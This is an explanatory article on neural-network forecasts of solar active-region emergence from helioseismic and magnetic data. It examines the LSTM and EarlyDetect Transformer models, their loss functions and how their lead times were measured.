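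The portal also shows how often magnetic flux starts to rise before a region's brightness starts to fall. In AR 11158, flux began to rise quickly at 22:00 on 10 February 2011, seven hours before the brightness began to fall. By then the flux had reached 10 per cent of its eventual maximum. Using the portal's default thresholds, Kasapis and colleagues found that flux rose first in 42 of the 50 regions. In the other eight, it grew too gradually to meet the threshold. The average lead was 16.25 hours, with a standard deviation of 18.53 hours.

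That average is longer than the 9.24 hours that NJIT reports for EarlyDetect, whose input includes the magnetic data. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they are based on different rules for when a region emerges, and the 9.24-hour figure does not account for false alarms.

### Training and test regions

Tirona and colleagues left out four of the 50 regions because of gaps and poor quality, although the SolARED paper describes the data as free of gaps. They used 41 of the remaining 46 for training and validation (checking the model's progress during training) and kept the other five for the final test. Kasapis and colleagues had tested their earlier networks on the same five.

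| Test region | First NOAA record | Largest area (millionths of the hemisphere) |
|---|---|---|
| AR 11698 | 15 March 2013 | 200 |
| AR 11726 | 20 April 2013 | 1,000 |
| AR 13165 | 12 December 2022 | 340 |
| AR 13179 | 30 December 2022 | 380 |
| AR 13183 | 6 January 2023 | 200 |

The test regions were chosen to represent both solar cycles in the data. The three latest resemble a real forecast, in which a model trained on the past has to predict the future. AR 11726 was reserved for testing because it grew quickly and produced many eruptions. The two regions from 2013 are a less realistic test, since the dataset runs from 2010 to 2023 and a model can learn from regions that emerged after them. Roy and colleagues recommend separate periods for training and testing, at least half a solar rotation apart, because the same magnetic structures come back into view about every 27 days.

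Tirona and colleagues trained the model only on the central row of nine tiles in each patch. No region in the group's earlier study covered more than 10 of the 81 tiles, and a network trained on the whole patch tended to learn the quiet Sun rather than emerging regions. The central row has a more even mix of the two, but emergence is far more common in it than on the Sun as a whole.

For the test, the researchers chose the row of tiles in which the magnetic flux had emerged. This was the central row in three regions and an adjacent row in the other two. They scored seven of the row's nine tiles, leaving out the quiet tile at each end. A forecaster could not choose the right row in advance and would have to run the model on all of them.

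### The sliding window

Ten days of hourly data give 240 values for each quantity in a tile. The team made training examples from these values with a 122-hour window, using the first 110 hours as input and the brightness over the last 12 hours as the model's forecast target. With five quantities, each input contains 550 numbers.

In the first window, the model uses hours 1 to 110 to forecast hours 111 to 122. The window then moves forward one hour at a time. In the last window, the model uses hours 119 to 228 to forecast hours 229 to 240. This gives 119 windows per tile. (The group's papers give 118, which is 240 minus 122, but that leaves out either the first or the last window.) With nine tiles in each of 41 regions, there are 43,911 windows.

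The roughly 44,000 windows are much less varied than they sound, with only 41 separate emergences among them, including those used for validation. Two successive windows share 109 of their 110 input hours, and neighbouring tiles often record the same region as it grows.

The model may have had to forecast the start of darkening in even fewer regions. The Sun turns by about 13 degrees a day as seen from Earth, so a ten-day track centred on the middle of the disc would begin about 67 degrees to the east. The SolARED paper puts the start at about 75 degrees. NOAA first recorded the median region about 8 degrees east of the middle, and the region would have reached that point roughly 105 to 120 hours into the series. But the earliest hour the model forecasts in training is hour 111. On this rough estimate, perhaps half the regions had begun to darken before then. The model could still learn from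 those regions how darkening continues or spreads to other tiles, but not how it first begins.

The team avoided this problem in the tests by using shorter inputs of 96 hours, or 72 hours for AR 11726, so that the first window would end before the region emerged.

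## The recurrent networks that came first

Between 2023 and 2026, members of the EarlyDetect team built several forecasting models using long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older type of network. EarlyDetect's 12-hour forecast and five test regions come from this work, and one of the LSTMs became its benchmark.

### Memory cells and gates

A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time. Each hour, it combines the new measurements with the hidden state, a set of numbers carried over from the hour before. A simple recurrent network rewrites the whole hidden state at every step, so older information soon disappears. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to reduce this loss. Its memory cells hold a second set of numbers, the cell state, and gates control how much of it changes.

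A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the new measurements and the previous hidden state. In each memory cell, the update at hour t is

c(t) = f × c(t − 1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh c(t),

where c is the stored value, h is the cell's part of the hidden state and g is a candidate for storage, calculated from the same information as the gates. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o how much of the result passes into the hidden state. With f near 1 and i near 0, a cell keeps its value almost unchanged. In principle, it could store a fall in acoustic power for two days and affect the forecast only when magnetic flux began to rise.

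In an LSTM, information from the first hour has to pass through every later hour to reach the forecast. A cell with a forget gate of 0.95 keeps only about 0.4 per cent of its original value after 109 steps, while one with a gate of 0.99 keeps about a third. In training, the error signal that corrects the network's weights travels the same path backwards and shrinks in the same way. Tirona and colleagues say they tried a Transformer because this may prevent an LSTM from learning that a change early in the series matters later. How serious the problem is over 110 hours depends on the gate values the network learns.

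### The first forecasts

In their first study, published in December 2023, Kasapis and colleagues gave an LSTM acoustic power and no magnetic data. They excluded 20 of the 61 regions in the group's first dataset because of gaps and poor quality, trained the network on 40 and kept AR 13179 to check it. The network had three layers of 64 cells. It used 80 hours of acoustic power in four frequency bands to forecast a tile's brightness over the next five hours.

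The team defined emergence by brightness because a new active region always darkens the surface. Magnetic flux would have been more sensitive to tile size and small-scale fields. Their rule required the scaled brightness to be below 0.8 and falling at a rate of at least 0.2 for 12 hours. They gave no unit for the rate, but it cannot be per hour, because the brightness would then fall by 2.4 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

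They compared the forecast with the observations in two tiles of AR 13179. The two agreed well in the tile that stayed quiet. In the tile that darkened, the forecast followed the general decline, most closely at the start, but the gap could widen as the region developed. The team concluded that the network could predict emergence at least five hours ahead. That suggests the sound waves carry useful information on their own, but one region is not enough to measure how often such a network would miss an emergence or raise a false alarm.

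The same month, Kasapis and colleagues reported on their conference poster that an LSTM could predict the fall in brightness up to 18 hours ahead "without false negatives", meaning it missed no emergence. The abstract doesn't include the number of false alarms, which matters because a network can avoid misses by predicting emergence too often.

### The 2024 model and its five test regions

In their next study, posted in September 2024, Kasapis and colleagues added magnetic flux to the model's input and extended the forecast to 12 hours. An encoder LSTM processes the input and passes its final cell and hidden states to a decoder LSTM, which produces the forecast. The team trained more than 200 versions on 40 regions and chose one called Model 8, which has three layers of 64 cells in both the encoder and the decoder.

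Model 8's average RMSE on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.130, higher than the 0.110 of a version that differed only in having 128 cells per layer. The team preferred Model 8 partly because it trained faster, but mainly because its emergence alarms were more accurate. A forecast can evidently follow the brightness curve closely and still get the start of the fall wrong. The team compared the versions on the same five regions used for the final results, so the lead times probably look better than they would on new regions. They also acknowledge choosing their definition of emergence to suit those five.

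Under that definition, a tile starts to emerge when its scaled brightness falls by more than 0.01 per hour for more than three hours, and a region starts to emerge when its first tile does. The lead time is the time from when the network issues the forecast to the observed onset. Because the network forecasts 12 hours ahead, a predicted drop that matches the observed onset gives a lead time of 12 hours, and one that comes eight hours late gives four hours.

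A live system would lose seven of those hours. It would have to wait three hours for the forecast curve to fall long enough to meet the rule, and four more for the velocity data needed to calculate each value of acoustic power. After subtracting this delay, the team reported lead times of 10 hours for AR 11726, 29 for AR 13165 and 5 for AR 13179. The alarm would have come three hours after the surface began to darken for AR 11698, and two hours after for AR 13183. Kasapis, Kitiashvili and colleagues (2024) had already presented the three lead times that August on a poster, *Using Long-Short Term Memory Models to Predict Solar Active Regions Emergence*.

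| Test region | Timing difference (hours) | Lead in the test (hours) | Lead after the 7-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR 11698 | +8 | 4 | −3 |
| AR 11726 | −4 | 17 | 10 |
| AR 13165 | −12 | 36 | 29 |
| AR 13179 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| AR 13183 | +7 | 5 | −2 |

The timing differences come from another poster on the same model, *Exploring the Capabilities of a Machine Learning Algorithm* (Kitiashvili, Kasapis and Kosovichev, 2024). Their sign is reversed here, so a negative number means the forecast curve fell too early. Subtracting each difference from 12 hours should give the lead in the test. The result matches for three regions and is an hour off for AR 11726, but for AR 13165 it is 24 hours instead of 36. In a later table by Tirona and colleagues, the LSTM is also 12 hours early in the tile where AR 13165 first darkened, which again gives a lead of 24 hours. The 36-hour figure may therefore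 include the 12-hour forecast length twice. If so, the longest published lead falls from 29 hours to 17.

The five timing differences average −0.2 hours, close to the +0.14 hours that Tirona and colleagues later found for the LSTM under a stricter rule. On average, the forecast curve fell when the observed curve did, and the lead time came from forecasting 12 hours ahead.

Kitiashvili and colleagues also state that the network detected emergence 5 to 48 hours before the time reported by NOAA. This is an easier comparison because NOAA issues its summary of active regions once a day, so part of the 48 hours could be the wait for the next summary.

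Kasapis and colleagues also scored 35 separate tiles after allowing for the seven-hour delay. The network raised no alarm for 15 of the 17 quiet tiles. It gave timely warning for 11 of the 18 tiles that darkened and late warning for the other seven. One false alarm came from a tile between the two sunspot groups forming in AR 11698, where patches of opposite polarity mixed. The magnetic flux rose and the sound waves weakened, but the field did not gather into a spot, so the surface stayed bright. Acoustic power in the 3–4 mHz band fell four hours before the flux rose. This may not be a precursor, because each power value includes velocity data from up to four hours after its nominal time, so the field could already have been affecting the measurement.

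### How much field had already emerged

Kasapis, Kitiashvili and colleagues published the final version of the study, *Prediction of Intensity Variations Associated with Emerging Active Regions*, in October 2025. Its abstract gives the lead time only as "several hours", but adds that when the network predicted emergence, the magnetic flux measured by SDO/HMI had already reached 4 to 9.6 per cent of its eventual maximum.

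The forecasts therefore came before the surface darkened but after some magnetic field had reached it. A percentage of the eventual maximum would not work as an alarm threshold, because a forecaster does not yet know that maximum, and 4 per cent may be easy to see in a large region but lost in the noise in a small one. The network also received the magnetic flux and could have relied on its early rise, although the abstract credits the analysis of sound waves. Testing the same network on flux alone would show how much the waves contributed.

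The 2023 network had no magnetic input, so it offers some evidence that the waves carry an early sign of emergence. The evidence is weak because the network forecast only five hours ahead, by which time weak surface field may already have been affecting the acoustic power. AR 11158 is a better example. On their poster, Kitiashvili and colleagues show its power at 2–3 mHz falling about a day before the region darkened, which would be some 17 hours before its flux began to rise quickly. However, AR 11158 was one of the training regions, and they identify 3–4 and 4–5 mHz as the most informative bands across the dataset.

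### Forecasting magnetic flux instead of brightness

In April 2026, Dogan and colleagues removed magnetic flux from the inputs and forecast it instead. Their networks use 110 hours of brightness and acoustic power to predict a tile's unsigned flux over the next 12 hours. This is a harder test of the sound waves' predictive value than Model 8 was, because the networks have no magnetic data from which to extrapolate a rise in flux.

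The study used 53 regions: 41 for training, seven for validation and the same five for testing. The separate validation group let the team choose the network's settings without looking at the test regions. They say the earlier LSTM studies leaked information by scaling all the data together, which theirs avoids. The team also trained the network on batches of examples instead of one tile after another, which makes it less likely to overfit to a single region.

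They compared two designs. MagFluxEnc-Dec has an encoder and a decoder, like Model 8, and its decoder produces the forecast one hour at a time, using each predicted value to calculate the next. An early mistake can therefore spread through the remaining hours. To steady the training, the team sometimes replaced the network's previous prediction with the observed value, a technique called teacher forcing. MagFluxLSTM is simpler. Its best version has four LSTM layers with 128 cells each, and after the last input hour it converts the top layer's hidden state h directly into all 12 predictions:

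ŷ = W h + b,

where W and b are weights learned in training. No prediction depends on another.

Most versions trained on a combined error,

L = α L_value + (1 − α) L_change.

L_value is the mean squared error in the flux, and L_change is the mean squared error in its change from one hour to the next. L_change penalises a forecast that reaches the right level but rises at the wrong time. The best network used α = 0.7.

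MagFluxLSTM with the combined error accounted for 89 of the 100 best settings in the team's automated search, and MagFluxEnc-Dec for only two. Dogan and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, on which a more complex network overfits more easily. The margin probably exaggerates the difference, because the search program tries more settings similar to those that have already done well, and because the ranking used the error in hourly change, which the combined error trains the network to reduce.

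For AR 11726, the chosen network's RMSE averaged 27.7 gauss across seven tiles, after the correction for position on the disc. That is about 4 per cent of the range of flux values in SuryaBench. The network correctly identified the five tiles where flux rose and the two where it did not.

To time the alarms, the team required scaled flux to grow by more than 0.01 per hour for four hours. The lead times of 3 to 10 hours again include the 12-hour forecast length, so the predicted rise came two to nine hours late in all five regions.

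| Test region | Lead in the test (hours) | After 4 hours for acoustic data | After 4 more hours to confirm the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR 11698 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| AR 11726 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| AR 13165 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| AR 13179 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| AR 13183 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

In the abstract, Dogan and colleagues give 3 to 10 hours for "operational-type settings" as well. In the body of the paper, they allow a four-hour delay for the acoustic data and conclude that three of the five forecasts would have succeeded. They leave out the other delay from the 2024 study, the wait to confirm that the change has lasted long enough. The last column, calculated from their figures, applies that delay, and only AR 13183 would then have had any warning.

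In AR 13183, flux rose in only one of the seven tiles, and the network raised the alarm there eight hours ahead. The region's 10-hour lead therefore seems to come from one of two neighbouring tiles where the team counted the alarm as false. A forecaster might not mind an error of one tile when a region is about to appear nearby. But across the five regions, the network raised false alarms in four of the 21 tiles where flux did not rise, and all of those tiles were close to an emerging region.

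## How EarlyDetect works

EarlyDetect replaces the LSTM's hour-by-hour memory with a Transformer, a network that compares all the hours in its input directly with one another. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced this design in 2017 to translate text. Tirona and colleagues' version takes 110 hours of measurements from one tile and predicts its brightness for each of the next 12 hours. They altered the standard Transformer in several places so that the forecast brightness would fall earlier.

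### From five numbers to 256

The input X is a table with 110 rows, one per hour, and five columns: four bands of acoustic power and the magnetic field. The network begins by turning each row into a vector, or list, of 256 numbers:

H = XW + P

This step is the embedding. W is a grid of learned weights with five rows and 256 columns, so each of the 256 numbers is a different weighted sum of the five measurements. The embedding gives the later layers room to store what they compute about each hour, such as whether acoustic power has been falling for some time, but it adds no information about the Sun.

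P adds a different learned vector at each of the 110 positions. A Transformer needs some position marker because its central operation ignores order. Without one, a tile whose acoustic power fell steadily would look the same to the model as a tile whose power rose through the same values.

### Self-attention

The central operation is self-attention, in which the network updates its description of each hour with information from all the others. It multiplies each hour's vector by three separate grids of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents what would be useful to know at that hour, the key represents what the hour has to offer, and the value is the information that the hour passes on. With the queries, keys and values for all 110 hours stacked in tables Q, K and V, the standard formula is

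Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of each query and key.

The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of hours. To find the score between hours i and j, the network multiplies the query of hour i by the key of hour j, number by number, and adds up the results. A high score means the query and key match. Longer vectors tend to produce larger scores because they have more terms to add, so the network divides the scores by √d to correct for this.

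The softmax function then turns the scores s in each row into positive weights that add up to 1:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₘ exp s(i, m)

Finally, the network multiplies each hour's value by its weight and adds the results, so the new vector for hour i is a weighted average of the values from the whole window.

Suppose one hour scores 3 and the other 109 score 0. The exponential of 3 is about 20, so that hour gets a weight of 20/129, or 16 per cent, and each of the others gets less than 1 per cent. In principle, the network could learn to match an hour when magnetic flux starts to rise with one two days earlier when acoustic power fell. An LSTM would have to carry the earlier change through 48 updates of its memory, while self-attention connects the two hours in one step.

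When processing each hour, the model can also use later hours in the window. This doesn't give it data from the forecast period, because all 110 input hours come before the 12 forecast hours.

### Eight heads and six layers

Each layer of EarlyDetect runs self-attention eight times in parallel. Each run, called a head, has its own learned weights and uses queries, keys and values of 32 numbers, so the eight heads together produce 256 numbers. One head could compare neighbouring hours while another compared hours several days apart, but the design doesn't assign these roles. The heads also include a learned adjustment for the number of hours between two time steps, based on a method that Shaw and colleagues proposed in 2018.

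The layer adds the output of self-attention to its input vectors, so it can leave them almost unchanged when attention contributes nothing useful. It then rescales each vector to a common range, which keeps training stable, and passes each hour's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. This network has two sets of weights with a non-linear function between them, so it can represent relationships that a weighted average can't, such as a fall in power that matters only when flux is above a certain level. The layer adds the network's output to the network's input and rescales again.

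EarlyDetect has six such layers. From the second layer on, the network compares vectors that already contain information from other hours, so it can build longer patterns from shorter ones.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length. For 110 hours, each head makes 12,100 comparisons, or about 581,000 across eight heads and six layers. Tirona and colleagues suggest that state-space models, whose computation grows only in proportion to length, might suit longer series better. At the present length, computing time is no obstacle to forecasting, since they measured about 7 milliseconds for a pass through the network.

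EarlyDetect has 5.8 million learned weights, about 31 times as many as the LSTM benchmark. If the feed-forward networks have the usual width of four times the embedding, the six layers account for about 4.7 million of them. The preprint may give the wrong settings or the wrong total for the standard Transformer used as a comparison. It lists three layers and 128 numbers per hour, which by the same calculation would put only about 0.6 million weights in the layers, but it gives a total of 5.0 million. That total would fit five layers with 256 numbers per hour, which is also within the range of settings the team tried.

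### From 110 hours to one forecast

After the sixth layer, the network still has 110 vectors and has to reduce them to one. A simple average would give every hour the same importance. The standard version instead uses a small additional network, the emergence detector, to assign a score to each hour, and then takes a weighted sum:

h = Σⱼ p(j) h(j),

where h(j) is the final vector for hour j and p(j) is its weight. The emergence detector's name is slightly misleading. The published loss function contains no separate target for it, so it learns which hours help to forecast brightness, without ever receiving a label that marks an emergence.

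A final set of weights, the prediction head, converts the 256 numbers in h directly into all 12 brightness values, as MagFluxLSTM does for magnetic flux.

Attention and pooling weights could show which hours influenced a forecast, but not which measurements did, because the embedding has already mixed the five inputs. Tirona and colleagues credit self-attention with picking out acoustic signals between 3 and 5 mHz. This is plausible because Kasapis and colleagues had found those bands most informative for their LSTM. Testing it would require retraining the network with one band removed at a time, but the preprint reports no such experiment, nor any version without the magnetic field.

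### A bias towards the start of the window

EarlyDetect differs from the standard Transformer first in how it calculates attention scores. Tirona and colleagues add a bias to each score before the softmax:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + w exp(−j / (0.3L))

Here q(i) and k(j) are the query and key, L is the length of the window, and j is the hour within the window, counted from 0. The preprint's text describes w as a learnable weight, but its table of settings lists w as fixed at 0.3, chosen from three options. If the network did adjust w during training, 0.3 would be only its starting value.

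With w = 0.3 and L = 110, the bias shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 33 hours. Adding the bias to an hour's score multiplies that hour's attention weight by the exponential of the bias, before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table gives the bias and this multiplier at four points.

| Position j | Hours before the first forecast hour | Bias | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
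| 0 | 110 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 33 | 77 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 66 | 44 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 109 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The bias therefore favours the oldest data in the window.

Tirona and colleagues justify the bias by saying that precursors are found in the earlier time steps. Precursors do come before emergence, but they aren't necessarily near the start of the input. The first 30 per cent of the window covers 110 to 78 hours before the forecast begins, while most of the reported acoustic precursors appear between a few hours and two days before emergence. If acoustic power fell 24 hours before a region darkened and the model issued its forecast 12 hours after the fall, the fall would be close to the end of the window, where the bias is almost zero (about 0.016).

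The shorter inputs in the tests change this somewhat. For four of the test regions, the favoured 30 per cent of the input runs from 96 to about 67 hours before the forecast. For AR 11726, with 72 hours of input, it runs from 72 to about 50 hours before. That is still earlier than most of the proposed precursors.

The bias appears to favour early time steps only mildly, although the preprint describes it as forcing the network to stay sensitive to them. If all the learned scores were equal, the bias would raise the first 33 hours' share of the attention from 30 to 33 per cent. A learned difference of 3 between two scores, as in the earlier example, has a far larger effect than a bias of 0.3. The network could also learn to cancel the bias, because the position vectors in P let its scores depend on where an hour falls in the window.

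More attention to old data could still help in a different way from the one Tirona and colleagues propose. The start of the window often shows the tile before anything has happened, so the model could use it as a baseline for judging recent changes.

### Early-weighted pooling

The team made a similar change to the pooling. EarlyDetect combines the emergence detector's scores using a weight that decays exponentially from the start of the window and stays fixed during training.

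The preprint doesn't give the fixed weight's rate of decay or how it is combined with the detector's scores. If the fixed weight falls as fast as the attention bias and multiplies the scores, the first hour counts 27 times as much as the last when the detector scores them equally. This would favor the first hour much more strongly than the attention bias does, because the bias is only a small term added before an exponential, while the fixed weight would act on the weights directly.

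If pooling favoured the first position, the forecast would not necessarily depend mainly on old measurements, because six layers of self-attention move information between hours before the vectors are pooled. The vector at the first position could therefore contain a good deal about the last day of data, and training would tend to put useful information there. The effect of the weighting is hard to tell without measurements of how strongly the forecast responds to each input hour.

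### A loss that makes lateness expensive

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its forecasts are. The standard Transformer's loss has three parts. The first is the mean squared error in brightness, and the second is the squared error in the change from each hour to the next. The third adds up how sharply the forecast curve bends, regardless of the observed curve, so it encourages smooth forecasts. Forecasting a sudden start to a fall in brightness increases this part of the loss, even when the forecast is correct.

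EarlyDetect keeps the squared error but drops the other two parts. Its loss is

L = L_MSE + 0.4 L_timing + 0.3 L_gradient.

The timing term is

L_timing = mean(ReLU(ŷ − y)),

where ŷ is the forecast brightness, y is the observed brightness and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A forecast that is too bright adds to the loss, and one that is too dark adds nothing. When a region darkens, a late forecast is too bright because it has not yet started to fall.

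In this invented example, the surface darkens by 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. One forecast has the right shape but is an hour early, and the other is an hour late.

| Hour | Observed | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Each forecast is wrong by 0.04 in three of the six hours, so both have a mean squared error of 0.0008. The early forecast is never too bright, so its timing term is zero. The late forecast is too bright by 0.04 in three hours, which averages 0.02 over the six hours. Multiplying this by 0.4 adds 0.008 to its loss. Excluding the gradient term, the late forecast's loss is 0.0088, 11 times the early forecast's 0.0008.

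The preprint describes the timing term as a penalty on forecasts that are too bright during a fall in intensity. The printed formula lacks this condition, so the term also applies in quiet hours and pushes the whole forecast towards darkness. This matters most when the network is unsure. For example, if a tile is equally likely to stay at 0.80 or darken to 0.60, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.70. Adding the timing term lowers the best forecast to 0.60, as if the darkening were certain. If the chance of darkening is one in four, the term lowers the best forecast from 0.75 to 0.70, which doubles the predicted fall.

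The loss thus makes the model forecast a fall on weaker evidence. Its forecasts can come earlier, while the signs are still ambiguous, but it will also forecast more falls that never happen. An early forecast from EarlyDetect does not by itself show that the network has found an earlier signal in the data, because this loss would make a network predict darkening sooner even if its information stayed the same.

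### The sign of the gradient term

The other addition concerns how steeply the brightness falls. Tirona and colleagues describe it as a penalty on forecasts whose slope is shallower than the observed one. The printed formula is

L_gradient = mean(ReLU(∇y − ∇ŷ)),

where ∇ is the change from one hour to the next. During a fall both changes are negative, and this appears to reverse the intended effect.

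As printed, the term penalises forecasts that fall more steeply than the observed brightness. If the observed brightness falls by 0.02 in an hour and the forecast falls by 0.05, the formula gives −0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.03, which is a penalty. If the forecast falls by only 0.01, the result is −0.01, which ReLU turns into zero. Swapping the two gradients would make the formula match the description. The error could be in the printed formula alone or also in the program, and the team's released code would show which version it used for training.

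The difference may have little effect on timing. In the six-hour example, the early and late forecasts each fall too steeply in one hour and not steeply enough in another. Both have a gradient term of 0.008, whichever sign the formula has. The sign also makes no difference in any other case where the forecast and the observed curve change by the same total amount over the period, because the excesses in one direction then equal those in the other. Adding the weighted gradient term brings the total loss to 0.0032 for the early forecast and 0.0112 for the late one.

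The sign matters when the forecast gets the total fall wrong. Suppose the surface darkens steadily by 0.20 over the 12 hours, and the forecast starts from the same brightness but falls steadily by only 0.10. The printed version adds nothing to the loss, while the version in the text adds about 0.003. But the timing term adds 0.02, because the forecast is too bright by 0.05 on average. Even with the printed sign, the two added terms together would push the network towards darker forecasts in a case like this.

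### Training and settings

During training, the program compares forecasts with observations in batches of 32 windows, calculates how each weight affected the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly. It stops when the loss on the validation data has not improved for 50 passes through the training data.

Tirona and colleagues train one set of weights on all regions and tiles and keep the training windows in order. They argue that this forces the network to learn features of emergence that hold everywhere, instead of details of particular tiles. Sharing the weights could have that effect, but keeping the order probably does not help. Successive windows from one tile are nearly identical, so a batch of 32 varies much less than a random batch would, and the weights may shift to fit the most recent tile. Programmers usually shuffle training data to avoid this.

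For the LSTM benchmark, the team restarted the optimiser for every tile. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights, using a running record of recent corrections to set the size of the next ones. The Transformers and the LSTM therefore differ in training as well as design.

The team tuned the settings of each version of the Transformer separately. EarlyDetect's best result used the largest values they tried for the timing weight (0.4), the gradient weight (0.3) and the attention bias (0.3), so even larger values might have worked better. It also used no dropout, a common protection against overfitting that randomly switches off some of the network's internal values at each training step. This is a little surprising for a model with 5.8 million weights and only 41 regions for training and validation.

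The list of settings also includes a "timing bias weight" of 0.1 and an "internal threshold" of −0.007. Neither appears in the published equations, so the program may make further adjustments for early detection.

### The filter that EarlyDetect leaves out

Tirona and colleagues also built versions with a one-dimensional convolutional filter, Conv1D, in front of the embedding. A convolution slides a short set of weights, the kernel, along a series and calculates a weighted sum at each position. For a kernel of three hours, the output at hour t is

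z(t) = k₁x(t − 1) + k₂x(t) + k₃x(t + 1).

In a three-hour kernel, equal weights of one third would give a moving average, while weights of −1, 0 and 1 would give the change in the series over two hours. The designers choose the kernel's length, but the network learns the weights in training. The team used lengths of 3, 7, 15 and 31 hours to cover changes lasting from a few hours to more than a day.

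EarlyDetect's developers expected the filter to extract short oscillations that might come before emergence, leaving self-attention to find relationships across the whole window. This division is reasonable because self-attention has to learn from the data that neighbouring hours are related, whereas a convolution has that assumption built in, which often helps when training data are scarce.

The filter mostly made forecasts worse in the tests, and EarlyDetect is the version without it. Kosovichev told NJIT that this result surprised the team most. He said the filter "averaged away the very faint fluctuations that provided the earliest warning." Tirona compared it to noise cancelling that removes part of the signal along with the noise.

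Kernels that act as moving averages could over-smooth the data. If a measurement drops by 0.1 for a single hour, a three-hour average reduces the drop to 0.033, and a 31-hour average reduces it to 0.003. But the kernels did not have to become moving averages, and the preprint doesn't include the weights they learned. Each hourly acoustic value also covers eight hours of velocity measurements, so a one-hour disturbance in the sound waves would affect about eight successive values, and a three-hour average would barely weaken it. Over-smoothing is therefore more plausible for the longer kernels, or for the magnetic field data, where each value comes from a single map.

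The filter also made the model harder to train on so few regions. The version that combines it with the early-detection changes has 19.1 million weights, more than three times as many as EarlyDetect, mainly because its best settings used 512 numbers per hour instead of 256. Overfitting could have hurt that version even if the filter had preserved every useful fluctuation. Comparing models that differ only in the filter, with the same width and number of layers, would help separate the two explanations.

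## How the lead time is measured and what the model comparison found

The preprint's headline figure of 4.73 hours is the average gap between when the forecast brightness begins to fall and when the observed brightness does. This differs from the notice a forecaster would receive, because the forecast itself looks up to 12 hours ahead. Tirona and colleagues used the same measure to compare EarlyDetect with the other three Transformers and the LSTM.

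### The onset rule

To find when a tile begins to darken, Tirona and colleagues take its brightness y on the 0-to-1 scale, calculate how fast it changes and smooth the result. The onset is the first hour of a period in which

dy/dt < −0.01 per hour for four consecutive hours.

This rule applies separately to the observed brightness and to each model's forecast. A tile has to darken by at least 0.04 in total, which is about 840 units of measured brightness based on the range Roy and colleagues give for the dataset.

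Under this rule, onset depends on how fast a tile darkens rather than how dark it becomes. A tile that darkened by 0.009 per hour would not reach onset, even after losing 0.22 over a whole day. A dip of 0.05 over four hours would count as onset, even if the tile then recovered. This affects EarlyDetect in particular because its forecast for some tiles dips before the main fall, and that dip can register as the predicted onset.

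Smoothing can also move the onset. If a steady tile starts to darken by 0.05 per hour, a three-hour average centred on the last steady hour includes one hour of the fall. That average is about −0.017, so it passes the threshold an hour early. With a fall of 0.02 per hour, the average would not pass the threshold until the fall had begun. The preprint doesn't give the width of the smoothing, so the size of this effect is unclear.

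The lead-time calculation sets no limit on the gap between the predicted and observed onsets. A predicted onset three days before the surface darkens counts as a very early detection, although a forecaster might well call it a false alarm. In one tile of AR 11698, EarlyDetect's predicted onset was 70 hours early, and that result was included in the average.

Tirona and colleagues average the gaps over the tiles in each region, then over the five regions. They leave out tiles where the model missed the darkening or predicted darkening that didn't happen, because those tiles have no gap to measure. The 2024 LSTM study instead timed each region by the first tile to darken.

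### Timing difference and warning time

The gap between the two onsets is the timing difference:

ΔT = predicted onset − observed onset

A negative value means that the forecast curve fell too early. Warning time is the number of hours from the moment the model issues a forecast to the observed onset. If every point on the forecast curve comes from a forecast made 12 hours earlier, then

warning time = 12 hours − ΔT.

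Kasapis and colleagues found that one tile of AR 13179 began to darken at 19:00 on 29 December 2022. The LSTM's forecast curve began to fall at 05:00 the next morning, a timing difference of +10 hours. The network had calculated that point on the curve 12 hours earlier, at 17:00 on 29 December, so it still gave two hours' warning.

In the other tile, the forecast curve fell at 17:00 on 29 December, but the surface did not begin to darken until 01:00 on the 30th. The timing difference was −8 hours and the warning time was 20 hours. Eight of those 20 hours came from the network's mistake of predicting the darkening too early.

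A perfect 12-hour forecast has a timing difference of zero and gives 12 hours' warning. A negative difference means the forecast was early, which is also an error, though often a less serious one than being late. Averaging the timing differences can hide errors, because early and late forecasts cancel out. Calculated from the preprint's tile results, the average size of the onset error, whether early or late, was 15.5 hours for the LSTM and 22.9 hours for EarlyDetect. EarlyDetect gives earlier alarms on average, but it is less accurate about when a tile will darken.

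### Which forecast hour the team scored

Each run of the model makes 12 predictions, so a researcher drawing one continuous curve from many runs has to choose which prediction to use from each. Kasapis and colleagues used the last, the forecast for 12 hours ahead. Dogan and colleagues did the same for magnetic flux and added 12 hours to the difference between the onsets to get their lead times.

Tirona and colleagues don't state which value they used, but their LSTM results suggest it was the last one. The 2024 study lists warning times for 18 tiles that darkened, and the preprint lists the LSTM's timing differences for the same tiles. For 15 of them, the 2024 warning time is exactly 12 hours minus the preprint's timing difference. This match would be very unlikely if the team had scored a different forecast hour. The team plotted all five models on the same graphs, so it probably treated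 the Transformers the same way.

### Why the LSTM's long leads disappeared

The LSTM's average timing difference in the preprint is +0.14 hours, whereas the 2024 study reported leads of 10 and 29 hours for two of the five regions. Tirona and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their stricter and more uniform test, which requires four hours of darkening instead of more than three. They suggest that earlier work may have benefited from thresholds tuned to individual events.

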